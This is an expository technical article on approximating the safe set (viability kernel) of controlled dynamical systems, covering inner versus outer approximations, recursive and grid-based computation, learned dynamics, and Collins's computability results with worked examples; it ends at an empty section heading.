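# Approximating the safe set from collected data when a controller learns its system's dynamics

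## The safe set, and what it means to approximate it from inside or outside

The safe set of a system is the set of states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For example, a car must not hit a wall, and a chemical reactor must not get hotter than its vessel can withstand. As long as the controller keeps the system in the safe set, the system never breaks a limit, whatever task it is performing. Engineers can rarely compute the set exactly, so they approximate it, increasingly for systems whose behaviour the controller is still learning from data.

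The *state* x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car driving towards a wall, these are the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The *input* u is what the controller can choose, here how hard to brake, and it is *admissible* if it is within its own limits. If time runs in steps, the *dynamics* are the rule x⁺ = f(x, u), which gives the next state x⁺ from the current state and input. For a car that brakes at u metres per second squared over a step of h seconds, the rule is v⁺ = v − uh and d⁺ = d − vh + uh²/2. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment, which for the car means every state with d ≥ 0.

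### Allowed states that are already lost

A state that satisfies every constraint now may still lead to a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to programs that supervise controllers, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is about to crash, even though its state is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything.

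A car braking from speed v at its top deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. At a = 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and about 200 m from 100 miles per hour. Derajić's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same boundary for a robot approaching a wall. The robot is safe exactly when its distance d to the wall satisfies d ≥ v²/(2a). For a car with a = 5 m/s², in 30 per cent of all combinations of speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 100 m, the car can no longer stop in time, even though it has not yet hit anything.

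This is why a controller cannot rely on checking the limit at each step. By the time the check fails, the last chance to prevent the failure may have passed many steps earlier. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) adds that once a trajectory leaves the safe set, it inevitably fails within finite time.

*Control invariance* replaces the word "forever" in the definition, which looks impossible to check, with a condition on a single step. A set is control invariant if every state in it has an admissible input that keeps the next state in the set. The controller can then stay in the set forever by choosing such an input at every step. For the car, the states with a non-negative margin d − v²/(2a) form such a set, because full braking keeps the margin constant until the car stops, and a stopped car can stay where it is.

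Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets*, define a safe set of states by this one-step condition. The safe set, defined by staying within the limits forever, is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. It contains every other such set because, by the argument just given, every state in one is safe. It is also control invariant itself. From any safe state, some sequence of inputs keeps the system within its limits forever. After the first input, the rest of the sequence keeps it within its limits from the next state, so the next state is safe too. That there is a single largest set follows from the fact, noted by Rungger and Tabuada (2016) in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, that the union of two such sets is another. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics that began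 in the 1970s, the safe set is called the *viability kernel*, and many papers on safe sets use that name.

A state can be in the safe set even if only one available input is safe, so a controller there can still choose a bad one. With 20 m of margin, the car can do almost anything for the next tenth of a second, but with no margin it must brake fully. A *safety filter* is a program that checks whether each proposed action would keep the system in the safe set and, if it would not, changes the action as little as possible so that it does.

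Some papers define the safe set in terms of one controller. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the states from which a *backup controller*, typically a simple one with poor task performance, keeps the system within its limits. This set is usually smaller than the set of states from which any controller could do so. A backup controller that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, so this definition counts a car travelling at that speed 60 m from the wall as unsafe, although its brakes could stop it in 40 m.

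Disturbances such as gusts of wind also shrink the set. *Robust* control invariance requires an input that keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance up to a stated bound.

### Erring on the inside and on the outside

For the car, a line or two of algebra gives the safe set. For a machine with many state variables and nonlinear dynamics, nobody can do this by hand. A standard recursion removes the lost states layer by layer, but the computation it requires can grow steeply with the number of state variables, and *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) describes exact computation as, in general, "extremely difficult if not impossible". In practice, engineers compute an approximation, and it matters a great deal whether it errs to the inside or the outside of the true set.

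An *inner approximation* lies within the safe set and may leave out some safe states. An *outer approximation* contains the whole safe set and may also include unsafe states. Suppose the car's true top deceleration is 5 m/s² and an engineer, unsure of the brakes, puts 4 into the formula. The formula then gives a minimum distance of 50 m at 20 m/s. This inner approximation limits performance because a controller that obeys it will never let the car be 45 m from the wall at that speed, although the car could stop from there with 5 m to spare. If the engineer puts in 6 instead, the minimum distance is only 33 m, which gives an outer approximation. A car at 35 m would pass the check but hit the wall at 7 m/s even under full braking.

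Safety analysis therefore needs an inner approximation of the safe set. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) states that the analysis is unsound unless the computed set is an under-approximation. Some popular tools produce one by design. A control barrier function, for example, is a function that is non-negative on a chosen set of states and comes with a rule for choosing inputs that keep the system in that set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, says that such functions are easier to obtain than the full safe set and generally give an inner approximation of it.

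However, a subset of the safe set guarantees only that its states are safe. For example, the states in which the car is at least 50 m away and travels at exactly 20 m/s are all safe, but the car leaves this set as soon as it brakes, so the set doesn't help the controller choose its next input. An inner set that is also control invariant does give a working controller, which only has to choose an input at each step that keeps the next state inside the set.

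An outer approximation contains every safe state, so any state outside it is certainly unsafe, but a state inside it may be safe or unsafe. If the outer approximation is empty, no state is safe and, as Rungger and Tabuada point out, no controller can enforce the limits. The designer then knows that the machine needs stronger actuators or looser limits, and that better software will not help.

*Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) says that outer sets give an idea of where the safe set lies and how it is structured, but are not very useful for control because they are not control invariant. Comparing an outer set with an inner set also shows how much the inner set could still grow. States in the inner set are safe, states outside the outer set cannot be kept safe, and states between the two are undecided. The constraint set is always an outer approximation,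 though a crude one, so an outer bound is available for every inner set. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026), which deals with obstacle avoidance, makes a similar division into a known safe set, a known unsafe set, and a region between them from which the system may end up in either, depending on the control.

Some methods can err in either direction. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that algorithms which compute the viability kernel on a grid of states are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. At any finite resolution, the result may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and it may label unsafe states as safe. Such a set cannot prove that the states inside it are safe or that the states outside it are unsafe.

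### How a small outer error grows

An outer set can be nearly right and still not be nearly as good as the safe set itself, even for a system with a single state variable. Let the dynamics be x⁺ = 2x + u, with inputs limited to |u| ≤ 0.5 and states to |x| ≤ 1. Without input, the state doubles at every step, so the input has to counteract this growth.

The safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5. From any state in that range the input u = −x gives x⁺ = x, so the system can stay put forever. Now start slightly above, at 0.51. The best the controller can do is push down with full force, u = −0.5, and the state then runs

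0.51, 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82, 1.14

and breaks the limit at the sixth step. Under the best input, x⁺ − 0.5 = 2(x − 0.5), so the distance to the safe set doubles each time, and any weaker input makes matters worse.

The outer approximation |x| ≤ 0.51 is only 2 per cent longer than the safe set, but a safety filter that relies on it will fail without warning. At x = 0.4, the filter allows the input u = −0.29 because the next state is 0.51, which is in the approximation. One step later, no admissible input can keep the state within 0.51. An inner approximation with an error of the same size, |x| ≤ 0.49, avoids this failure because it is control invariant. It excludes only the safe states with |x| between 0.49 and 0.5.

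A thousandfold improvement in accuracy delays the violation by only ten steps. The state breaks the limit at step nine when it starts from 0.501, and at step nineteen when it starts from 0.500001.

Kashani and Danielson (2023), in *Data-driven Invariance for Reference Governors*, state the general lesson that "approximations of an invariant set are not approximately invariant", citing earlier work by the control theorist Milan Korda. How serious the consequences are depends on the dynamics. The doubling occurs in an unstable system, whose state diverges without control. The consequences are milder for the braking car. With 39 m to stop instead of the required 40, it still crashes into the wall, but at about 3 m/s.

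An outer set can sometimes still be used if the limits can be relaxed. For a broad class of linear systems, Rungger and Tabuada enlarge an outer set slightly to obtain an invariant one, provided that both state and input may exceed their limits by a small amount that the engineer fixes in advance. In the example, raising the input limit from 0.5 to 0.51 makes |x| ≤ 0.51 invariant. This is acceptable if the designer set the limit with some margin, but not if 0.5 is the most the motor can deliver.

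### When the controller has to learn the dynamics

So far we have assumed that f is known. *Learned dynamics* are a model of f fitted to recorded states and inputs. Schoellig and colleagues write that such a model inevitably has some error because the data are finite. The exact size and direction of that error are unknown.

The direction of the model's error determines whether the computed safe set is too large or too small. Suppose the true rule is still x⁺ = 2x + u, but a fit to noisy data gives 1.9 instead of 2. The fitted model's safe set is |x| ≤ 0.556, an outer approximation that is 11 per cent too long even though the coefficient is only 5 per cent too small. A controller that uses this set may let the state reach 0.55, from which the real state goes to 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.3. Had the fit given 2.1, the set would have been |x| ≤ 0.455, a harmless inner approximation. An engineer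 who sees only the fitted coefficient cannot tell which kind of approximation it has produced. Amine and colleagues make the general point that a controller with an approximate model may pick an input that looks fine but sends the real state out of the safe set.

A bound on the error corrects this problem. If the engineer knows that the coefficient is off by at most 0.1, then the predicted next state is off by at most 0.1 anywhere in the constraint set, and the engineer can apply the robust definition by treating the error as the disturbance. For the fitted value of 1.9, this gives |x| ≤ 0.444, which is inside the true safe set, |x| ≤ 0.5. This result depends on the bound, which has to come from somewhere other than the fitted model.

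The data are also patchy. Gronauer and colleagues call the accuracy of a learned model a very strong assumption, since the model can only be good where data exist. They begin with data from a cautious backup controller, which stays in a small region of the state space. This controller rarely or never visits the edge of the safe set, where a small error does the most damage.

Even for visited states, the records may not show whether the state is safe. Kashani and Danielson observe that each recorded state comes with only the one input the controller applied, while control invariance depends on whether any admissible input would have worked. A car that coasts into the wall from 45 m at 20 m/s started in a safe state and crashed because it coasted. Records can also make an unsafe state look safe. The run from 0.51 stays within its limit for only five steps, so a log that stops there shows no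 violation.

Finally, the estimate has to change while the system runs. New data improve the model, and a better model gives a different set, so Gronauer and colleagues recompute their estimate in every round of training. To collect informative data, the controller must go to new states, and the current estimate determines which of those it may enter. An estimate that errs inwards slows learning but does no other harm, and later data can correct it. Later data may correct an outward error too late. If the controller let the state reach 0.53 because it relied on the fitted 1.9, refitting to 2.0 one step later would give the right set, but the state would already be outside it and no admissible input could bring it back.

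## 1970s to 2000s: computing the safe set exactly, and what it costs

When an engineer knows the dynamics exactly, a one-line recursion can compute the safe set. It starts from the constraint set and, in each round, removes states from which the controller cannot keep the system within its limits. Rungger and Tabuada trace the recursion to a 1972 paper by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, which Amine and colleagues credit to Bertsekas and I. B. Rhodes. The recursion never removes a safe state, but it may never finish, and each round can take an enormous amount of computation.

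### How the recursion works

The *predecessor set* of a set Ω, written Pre(Ω), contains the states from which some admissible input reaches Ω in one step. With Ω₀ as the constraint set, the recursion is

Ωₖ₊₁ = Pre(Ωₖ) ∩ Ωₖ.

The first round removes every state that will break a limit at the next step whatever the controller does. The second removes every state from which all inputs lead out of the remaining set, and so on. Li and Liu (2016) point out in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* that Ωₖ, the set left after k rounds, is the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits for k steps. For the car heading towards a wall, with steps of a tenth of a second, Ω₁₀ contains all the states from which the car can avoid the wall for one more second, including many from which it cannot avoid hitting the wall later.

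Every Ωₖ contains the safe set. Ω₀ does because a safe state breaks no limit now. If Ωₖ does, then so does Ωₖ₊₁, because a safe state has an input that leads to another safe state, which lies in Ωₖ, so the first state is in Pre(Ωₖ) and is kept in Ωₖ₊₁. Stopping the recursion early therefore gives an outer approximation. This approximation is usually not control invariant, since from some states in Ωₖ the best the controller can do is reach Ωₖ₋₁, then Ωₖ₋₂, and so on down to Ω₀, after which it must break a limit.

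If a round removes nothing, every state in Ωₖ has an input that keeps the next state in Ωₖ. Ωₖ is then control invariant, and since it contains the safe set, it is the safe set. If a round removes all the remaining states, no state is safe.

Often neither happens, and the natural candidate for the safe set is then the set of states that survive every round. These states may not be safe. A state survives every round if, for each k, some sequence of inputs avoids failure for k steps, but the sequence may be different for each k. For example, suppose a machine takes any whole number n as its first input, then counts down from n and crashes at zero. Its starting state survives every round because a large enough n lasts any given number of steps, but no n lasts forever.

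This cannot happen if the dynamics are continuous and the sets of allowed states and inputs are *compact*, meaning bounded and containing their own edges. (The whole numbers are not compact because they are unbounded.) Amine and colleagues give a slightly more general form of the following argument. If a state x survives every round, then for each k there is an admissible input uₖ that sends x into Ωₖ. Because the inputs come from a compact set, some subsequence of them converges to an admissible input u. By continuity, the next states along that subsequence converge to f(x, u). The sets are nested, so for any fixed j, the next states with k ≥ j all lie in Ωⱼ. Since Ωⱼ contains its own edge, f(x, u) lies in it too. This holds for every j, so u sends x to a state that also survives every round. The surviving states therefore form a control invariant set, and they are exactly the safe set.

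### The double integrator, worked through

A *double integrator* is a system whose input changes its speed and whose speed changes its position. Amine and colleagues use the version

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u,

with position |x₁| ≤ 15, speed |x₂| ≤ 10 and input |u| ≤ 5. The constraint set is a rectangle of 30 by 20, with an area of 600.

In the first round, a state is kept if some admissible u gives |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 15 and |x₂ + u| ≤ 10. The next position doesn't depend on u, so the first condition is a new constraint on the state. The second removes no states because u = 0 satisfies it everywhere in the rectangle. The new constraint cuts a triangle of area 50 off each of two opposite corners, leaving an area of 500.

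In the second round, the next state must also satisfy the new constraint, so |x₁ + 2x₂ + u| ≤ 15. Some input between −5 and 5 achieves this exactly when |x₁ + 2x₂| ≤ 20. The same input must also keep the next speed within 10. The input limit, the new constraint and the speed limit each confine u to an interval, and intervals share a common point whenever every pair of them overlaps, as every pair does here. The round therefore adds only |x₁ + 2x₂| ≤ 20, which removes two triangles of area 12.5 each and leaves an area of 475. For example, it removes the state with position 4 and speed 10. The next position is 14, which is allowed, but even full braking leaves a speed of 5, so the position after that is 19, which exceeds the limit of 15.

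The third round requires |x₁ + 3x₂ + 2u| ≤ 20, which some input can satisfy if and only if |x₁ + 3x₂| ≤ 30. Every remaining state already meets this condition, with equality at position 0 and speed 10 or −10. The round therefore removes nothing, and the remaining states form the safe set, an eight-sided polygon that covers 79 per cent of the constraint set. Two rounds are enough because full braking stops the system from its top speed in two steps. For example, from position 0 and speed 10, the system moves to position 10, then to 15, and stays there.

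Amine and colleagues computed this set in 0.19 seconds on a laptop and also report two iterations and eight constraints.

### Linear systems on which it never stops

The recursion does not always end so neatly, even in one dimension. Take again the system x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 1. If Ωₖ is the interval |x| ≤ r, the next round keeps the states with 2|x| − 0.5 ≤ r, that is |x| ≤ (r + 0.5)/2. Starting from r = 1, the radii are

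1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.53125, …

or 0.5 + 0.5ᵏ⁺¹ in general. Each round halves the excess over the true radius of 0.5, and no round removes all of it. The radii also explain why the run from 0.51 lasted as long as it did. The state 0.51 lies in Ω₅, whose radius is 0.516, but not in Ω₆, whose radius is 0.508, so the controller can hold it for five steps and no more.

The example above shows that the recursion may never end, even for a deterministic linear system with polytopic constraints. (A *polytope* is a bounded region with flat faces, described by finitely many linear inequalities.) The example is linear and has no disturbance, and its limits are intervals, which are one-dimensional polytopes. Some papers nevertheless state that the recursion always ends after finitely many steps for such systems. Amine and colleagues, for example, cite a 2017 textbook by Borrelli, Bemporad and Morari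 for this claim, which is true of their double integrator but not in general. Rungger and Tabuada say that finite termination fails in this setting when the system is controllable (its inputs can steer it from any state to any other if limits are ignored) and the polytopes have the origin in their interior. Li and Liu name the lack of finite termination as the main reason why exact computation is hard even for linear systems.

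Rungger and Tabuada give a two-variable example with a disturbance, in which the recursion tightens a single face of a triangle. The lower limit on the second variable rises from 26 to 26.33, then to 26.44, and approaches 26.5 without reaching it. Here each round removes two thirds of the remaining error. In both examples, a few rounds give a very accurate set, but it is still an outer approximation and is not control invariant.

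### Stopping early with a set that a controller can use

Rungger and Tabuada propose stopping once further rounds change the set little, and then repairing it. For a system with n state variables, they stop when every state in Ωᵢ lies within a tolerance ε of Ωᵢ₊ₙ. From a state in Ωᵢ₊ₙ, the controller can follow a plan that ends n steps later in Ωᵢ. The new state is within ε of some state in Ωᵢ₊ₙ, so the controller can follow that nearby state's plan while canceling the small difference. Because the system is linear, it can do both by adding the two inputs. If the system is controllable, it can cancel a difference of size ε in n steps, with extra inputs and deviations from the planned states of at most cε, where c is a constant computed beforehand with a linear program.

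The small amount by which the state and input may have to exceed their limits is cε. In the one-variable example, c is 2 because cancelling a deviation of 0.01 takes an extra input of 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the recursion stops after computing Ω₆, and the resulting set is invariant if the input is allowed to reach 0.52 instead of 0.5.

When the limits are hard, the engineer needs an inner approximation instead. Rungger and Tabuada obtain one by keeping a state in each round only if some input brings the next state into the current set with a margin of ρ. The recursion stops when every state of the previous set lies within ρ of the new one. With ρ = 0.01, the example stops after six rounds at |x| ≤ 0.498. This set is control invariant under the original limits and omits less than half a per cent of the safe set. After six rounds, the ordinary recursion reaches |x| ≤ 0.508, which is about four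 times as far from 0.5 and includes states outside the safe set.

The stopping rule works because a surviving state can reach the previous set with a margin of ρ, and the previous set sticks out of the new one by at most ρ, so the next state must land in the new one. This last step is valid for convex sets. Rungger and Tabuada also state their theorem for non-convex sets, but the step can fail if the new set has a hole narrower than the margin. For example, suppose the system x⁺ = 2x + u has only two inputs, 0.95 and −0.95, and ρ is 0.1. The first round keeps the states with |x| between 0.025 and 0.925, which already satisfies the stopping rule. But from 0.475 the inputs lead either to 1.9, which breaks the limit, or to 0, which is in the hole. An engineer can catch such a failure by testing whether the final set lies inside its own predecessor set, which Li and Liu show is equivalent to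 control invariance.

An even simpler method works for controllable linear systems without disturbances. The recursion can start from the single state 0 instead of the constraint set, and each round adds the states from which the controller can reach the current set. In the example, the radii are then 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5 from below. Each set is control invariant, so the engineer can stop at any time and have a working controller. Rungger and Tabuada note that for polytopes with the origin in their interior, the sets fill the whole safe set in the limit, except perhaps its edge. An engineer can therefore approximate the safe set of such a system from inside and outside if the system is known. Between 2004 and 2007, theorists showed that for general nonlinear systems, one of these approximations is harder to obtain than the other.

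### The cost of polytopes

For a linear system, each round finds the states for which a suitable input exists. The program writes down the inequalities that the state and input must satisfy together, then eliminates the input, which geometrically means projecting a polytope onto fewer dimensions. One way to eliminate a single input is to pair each lower bound on it with each upper bound, as in the second round of the double integrator. By the third round there were four bounds on each side, giving sixteen pairs, none of which added anything.

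The number of pairs can grow very fast. Eliminating one input from 100 inequalities, half of them lower bounds and half upper bounds, can produce 2,500 new ones. If these also divide equally, eliminating a second input can produce more than 1.5 million. Most are redundant, but finding out which ones typically requires solving a linear program for each. The next round then begins with the remaining faces.

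Rungger and Tabuada report that the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of rounds in the worst case. They did not see such growth when they tested their method on a rotorcraft with two positions and two velocities that had to avoid up to ten rectangular obstacles. With five obstacles and gusts of up to a tenth of the top acceleration, the method met their stopping rule by the third round at a tolerance of 0.01. This is encouraging, though four state variables are few. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers avoid iteration altogether for linear systems with many more variables. They write down an invariant set in closed form in a space with additional variables, then project it back once. The resulting set is an inner approximation by construction, but it need not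 be the largest one.

This representation fails for nonlinear dynamics, because the predecessor set of a polytope generally has curved sides. Brown and colleagues cover the region with boxes instead. They discard a box if no input can bring any of its states into the current set, and keep it if a single input brings the whole box into the current set. Otherwise they cut the box in half and test both halves, until the pieces are smaller than a chosen width. Leaving out the undecided pieces gives an inner approximation of the round's true result, and keeping them gives an outer one. Li and Liu use a similar subdivision for systems that switch between finitely many modes.

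In both methods, the computation is concentrated at the edge of the set. Brown and colleagues explain that treating states near the edge exactly would require infinite precision. They therefore require a margin, as Rungger and Tabuada do, and compute sets in which every state can move to a point at least a distance r from the edge.

### Grids and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The most general approach divides the state space into cells and processes them one by one. It makes few assumptions about the dynamics, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, two variables give 10⁴ cells and four give 10⁸, which take up 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The standard model of a drone has twelve variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. It needs 10²⁴ cells, and a computer processing a billion cells per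 second would take more than 30 million years to go through them once.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the best-known method of this kind. It assigns each state a number rather than a yes or no. Let l(x) measure how far the state is from breaking a limit, with negative values for states that already break one. Set V₀ = l and repeat

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of Vₖ(f(x, u)) }.

Vₖ(x) is then the smallest margin the system will have over the next k steps if the controller makes that margin as large as it can. A state belongs to Ωₖ exactly when Vₖ(x) ≥ 0, so this recursion finds the same sets as the predecessor recursion and also gives each state's margin. In continuous time it becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which solvers approximate on a grid. Papers in this field often describe the complement of the safe set, the *backward reachable set*, from which the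 controller cannot avoid failure.

A suitable solver provably converges to the true V as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* cites a classical error bound proportional to the square root of the time step, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the time step to a quarter. If the grid spacing shrinks in proportion, a system with three variables needs 64 times as many cells and four times as many steps, or 256 times the work.

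### Why a finite grid can err on either side

A program that stores values only at grid points, and rounds each next state to the nearest one, can label an unsafe state safe. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, again with inputs up to 0.5 in magnitude, the best input moves the state from 0.6 to 0.7. On a grid with a spacing of 0.3, the program rounds 0.7 back to 0.6, so the state appears to stay there forever and the program labels it safe. The real state breaks its limit at the third step, even under the best inputs.

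The opposite error occurs if the program tries only some of the inputs. With a spacing of 0.12 and the inputs −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the lowest state it can reach from 0.48 in one step is 0.56, which it rounds up to 0.60. The computed states then grow past the limit, so the program labels 0.48 unsafe, although an input of −0.48 would keep the state there. A real computation both rounds states and samples inputs, so both errors can affect the same set.

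A more careful method treats each cell as a set of states, not as a point. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* builds a graph with an arrow from one cell to another if some input can take some state in the first to a state in the second. It keeps the cells that start an endless path of arrows, cuts them in half and repeats the process. This gives an outer approximation of the safe set, because a path may enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, which no real trajectory can do. In the example, the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 has an arrow to itself and is kept, although 0.5 is its only safe state.

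The proof assumes that the program knows the full image of every cell. In its two test problems, each with two state variables, the paper instead sampled ten points near the edges of each cell and five inputs, so a missed arrow could remove a safe cell. The paper's inner approximation also relies on a margin of 0.001, but the cells in the nonlinear example are still about 0.03 wide after 16 halvings. The margin is too small to cover the difference between two states in the same cell, so the plotted inner sets are plausible but not proven. The paper mentions interval arithmetic as a fix for the sampling problem. This method calculates with ranges of numbers and returns a range that certainly contains the result.

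### What recent methods guarantee, and how far they reach

*A Quantitative Approach* gets sound results at any resolution by computing a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each cell. It needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, a number L such that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after one step under the same input. The program uses L and the next state of a cell's centre to draw a box that is certain to contain the next states of the whole cell. It calculates the pessimistic value as if the system lands in the worst cell that this box touches, and the optimistic value as if it lands in the best. If the pessimistic value is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If the optimistic value is zero or negative, no state in it is safe. The program leaves the remaining cells undecided and can split them further.

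The program can guarantee that a cell is lost only if it has tried every input, so this guarantee applies directly to systems with finitely many inputs. For a continuous range of inputs, the box must grow to cover the inputs between the samples. The program can guarantee that a cell is safe without trying every input, because one good input is enough. Both guarantees apply to the sampled system and do not cover what happens between time steps.

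The paper tested the method on a car that drives at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle, a system with three state variables. The grid had 120 cells per axis, or 1.73 million in total. The program certified 56 per cent of the cells as safe and 27 per cent as lost. It left 17 per cent undecided, a considerable share for such a small system.

The other published run times are for a harder task, in which the system must also reach a target. For the same car and the same number of cells, the program took 2.7 seconds. ROCS 2.0, an existing tool that also gives sound inner approximations, took 18 seconds at a comparable resolution and 1,443 seconds at a finer one, and it certified less. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver took 8,046 seconds and gave no guarantee on either side, though the comparison is uneven because it solved a continuous-time problem over a horizon of 25 seconds.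 The program also ran on four other systems, splitting undecided cells as it went, on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory:

| System | State variables | Computing time | Share of state space decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (no input) | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Double integrator in the plane | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 64 s for eight rounds of splitting | 11.5% |

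On a laptop, the program ran out of memory in the ninth round for the bicycle model, which has five variables. Splitting only the undecided cells saves a lot of work, but the program must still store every cell and the cells it can lead to. A larger machine would help little, because each added variable multiplies the number of cells.

Neural solvers are meant to avoid this growth by representing V with a neural network instead of a grid. The network is trained, for instance, by penalising it wherever it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. The memory needed depends on the size of the network, not on the number of grid cells. However, *A Quantitative Approach* notes that the resulting approximations generally come with no guarantee of correctness. Even if the average training error is small, the learned V can have the wrong sign at a particular state. An error of 0.05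 is harmless where the true margin is 1, but where the true margin is −0.01 it can make a lost state look safe. The learned set may therefore include lost states or exclude safe ones, as can happen with an ordinary grid solver. Some researchers add a check after training that certifies a small neighbourhood around each state the controller queries.

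## 2004 to 2007: why outer approximations can be computed when inner ones cannot

Nearly all the methods above start from an exact rule x⁺ = f(x, u). Between 2004 and 2007 Pieter Collins, then at the Centrum voor Wiskunde en Informatica in Amsterdam, worked out what a program can compute when it has only approximations of f. He found that it can approximate the safe set from outside to any precision, but from inside it can only reach states that are safe with some margin, and there may be no such states.

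### Approaching a set from one side

Collins uses a theory of computation in which a program can read its input to any accuracy and runs forever, printing better and better results. Anything it has printed by a given moment depends on only finitely many approximations of f. The program would print the same results for every system that fits those approximations, so the results must be correct for all of them.

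A set is *upper-semicomputable* if a program can print outer approximations that shrink onto it, eventually ruling out every state outside the set. It is *lower-semicomputable* if a program can print inner approximations that grow to fill it. With convergence from only one side, the program can't determine how close its current approximation is to the set. For the system x⁺ = 2x + u, the outer radii 0.516 and 0.508 are consistent with a true radius of either 0.5 or 0.3.

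*Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2007) proves that the viability kernel and the *invariance kernel* of a compact constraint set are both upper-semicomputable. The invariance kernel is the set of states from which the system stays within its limits whatever the inputs, so it is the relevant set when the inputs are disturbances.

The proof for the viability kernel uses the recursion whose iterates shrink onto the safe set. If a state is unsafe, there is some k such that every sequence of k inputs breaks a limit. Each sequence breaks it by a positive amount, and these amounts have a positive minimum because the inputs come from a compact set. Every sequence therefore still breaks a limit under any approximation of f with a small enough error. A program that keeps increasing the horizon and the accuracy of the approximation will eventually identify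 every unsafe state.

A computation may never confirm that a safe state is safe. Surviving k steps doesn't prove that the state will survive step k + 1, and if the state has no margin, there is always some system within the current error bound under which it fails.

Ruling a state out of the viability kernel requires showing that no input keeps the system in the safe set, which takes bounds on f that cover everything the inputs can do. A state can be ruled out of the invariance kernel by finding a single input that leads out of the safe set, so Collins needs only approximations of f from below, which list only places the system can certainly go.

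### A doomed state that looks safe for 160 steps

Collins (2004), in *Continuity and computability of reachable sets*, illustrates the difficulty with the rule x⁺ = x + x² − 9x⁴ + ε, where ε is a small constant, and asks which states the system can reach. Dropping the fourth-power term gives a simpler example for safe sets:

x⁺ = x + x² + ε, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and no input.

At ε = 0, the state 0 stays where it is. Any state x between −1 and 0 moves to x(1 + x), which lies between −0.25 and 0, so it never leaves [−1, 0]. Any state above 0 grows at every step until it passes 1. The safe set is therefore [−1, 0], half of the constraint set.

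For any ε above 0, the safe set is empty. The state rises by x² + ε at each step, which is at least ε, so it passes 1 after at most about 2/ε steps wherever it starts. With ε = 0.01, the run from 0 begins

0, 0.010, 0.020, 0.031, 0.041, 0.053, …

and stands at 0.14 after ten steps. Then it speeds up, passes 0.46 and 0.69, and breaks the limit at step 17. With ε = 0.0001 the state has only reached 0.015 after a hundred steps. It is still within its limits at step 160 and breaks them at step 161.

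The state spends most of that time near 0, where x² contributes little, and the total time is roughly 1.57/√ε. Dividing ε by 100 therefore makes the state take about ten times as long to leave its limits. With ε = 2 × 10⁻¹², it stays within them for more than a million steps.

The outer recursion works in all these cases. At ε = 0.01 it removes the last remaining state in round 29, and at ε = 0.0001 it does so after a little over 300 rounds. In both cases this proves that no state is safe. At ε = 0 the recursion never ends, and its sets shrink towards [−1, 0].

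### What this means for a learned model

Suppose an engineer fits the offset from data and knows a bound on the error. An outer approximation must include every state safe for at least one offset within the bound, and an inner approximation may include only states safe for all of them. For a small negative offset −c, the safe set is [−1, √c], because the state stops rising at −√c and runs away only from above √c. The approximations the engineer can prove correct all start at −1, so the table gives only their upper ends. The fitted offset in each case equals the true one.

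| Error bound | True offset 0: outer | True offset 0: inner | True offset −0.0001: outer | True offset −0.0001: inner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | empty | 0.101 | empty |
| 0.00005 | 0.0071 | empty | 0.0123 | 0.0070 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | empty | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |

If the true offset is 0, more data keep improving the outer set but never produce an inner one. Every error bound, however small, allows a positive offset, and with a positive offset no state is safe. This applies to the state −0.5 as well as to 0, because the trajectory from −0.5 approaches 0 slowly and a positive offset would carry it past 0. If the true offset is −0.0001, the inner set is empty until the error bound drops below 0.0001, and then it immediately contains almost the whole safe set.

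So a model with a known error bound cannot certify states that are safe with no margin. Nor can a long record. A log of 160 steps within the limits is consistent with both ε = 0.0001 and ε = 0, and with ε = 0 the log could be any length. Longer logs narrow the range of possible offsets, since a decent sensor can detect a drift from 0 to 0.015, but they never narrow it to exactly 0.

### The best inner approximation

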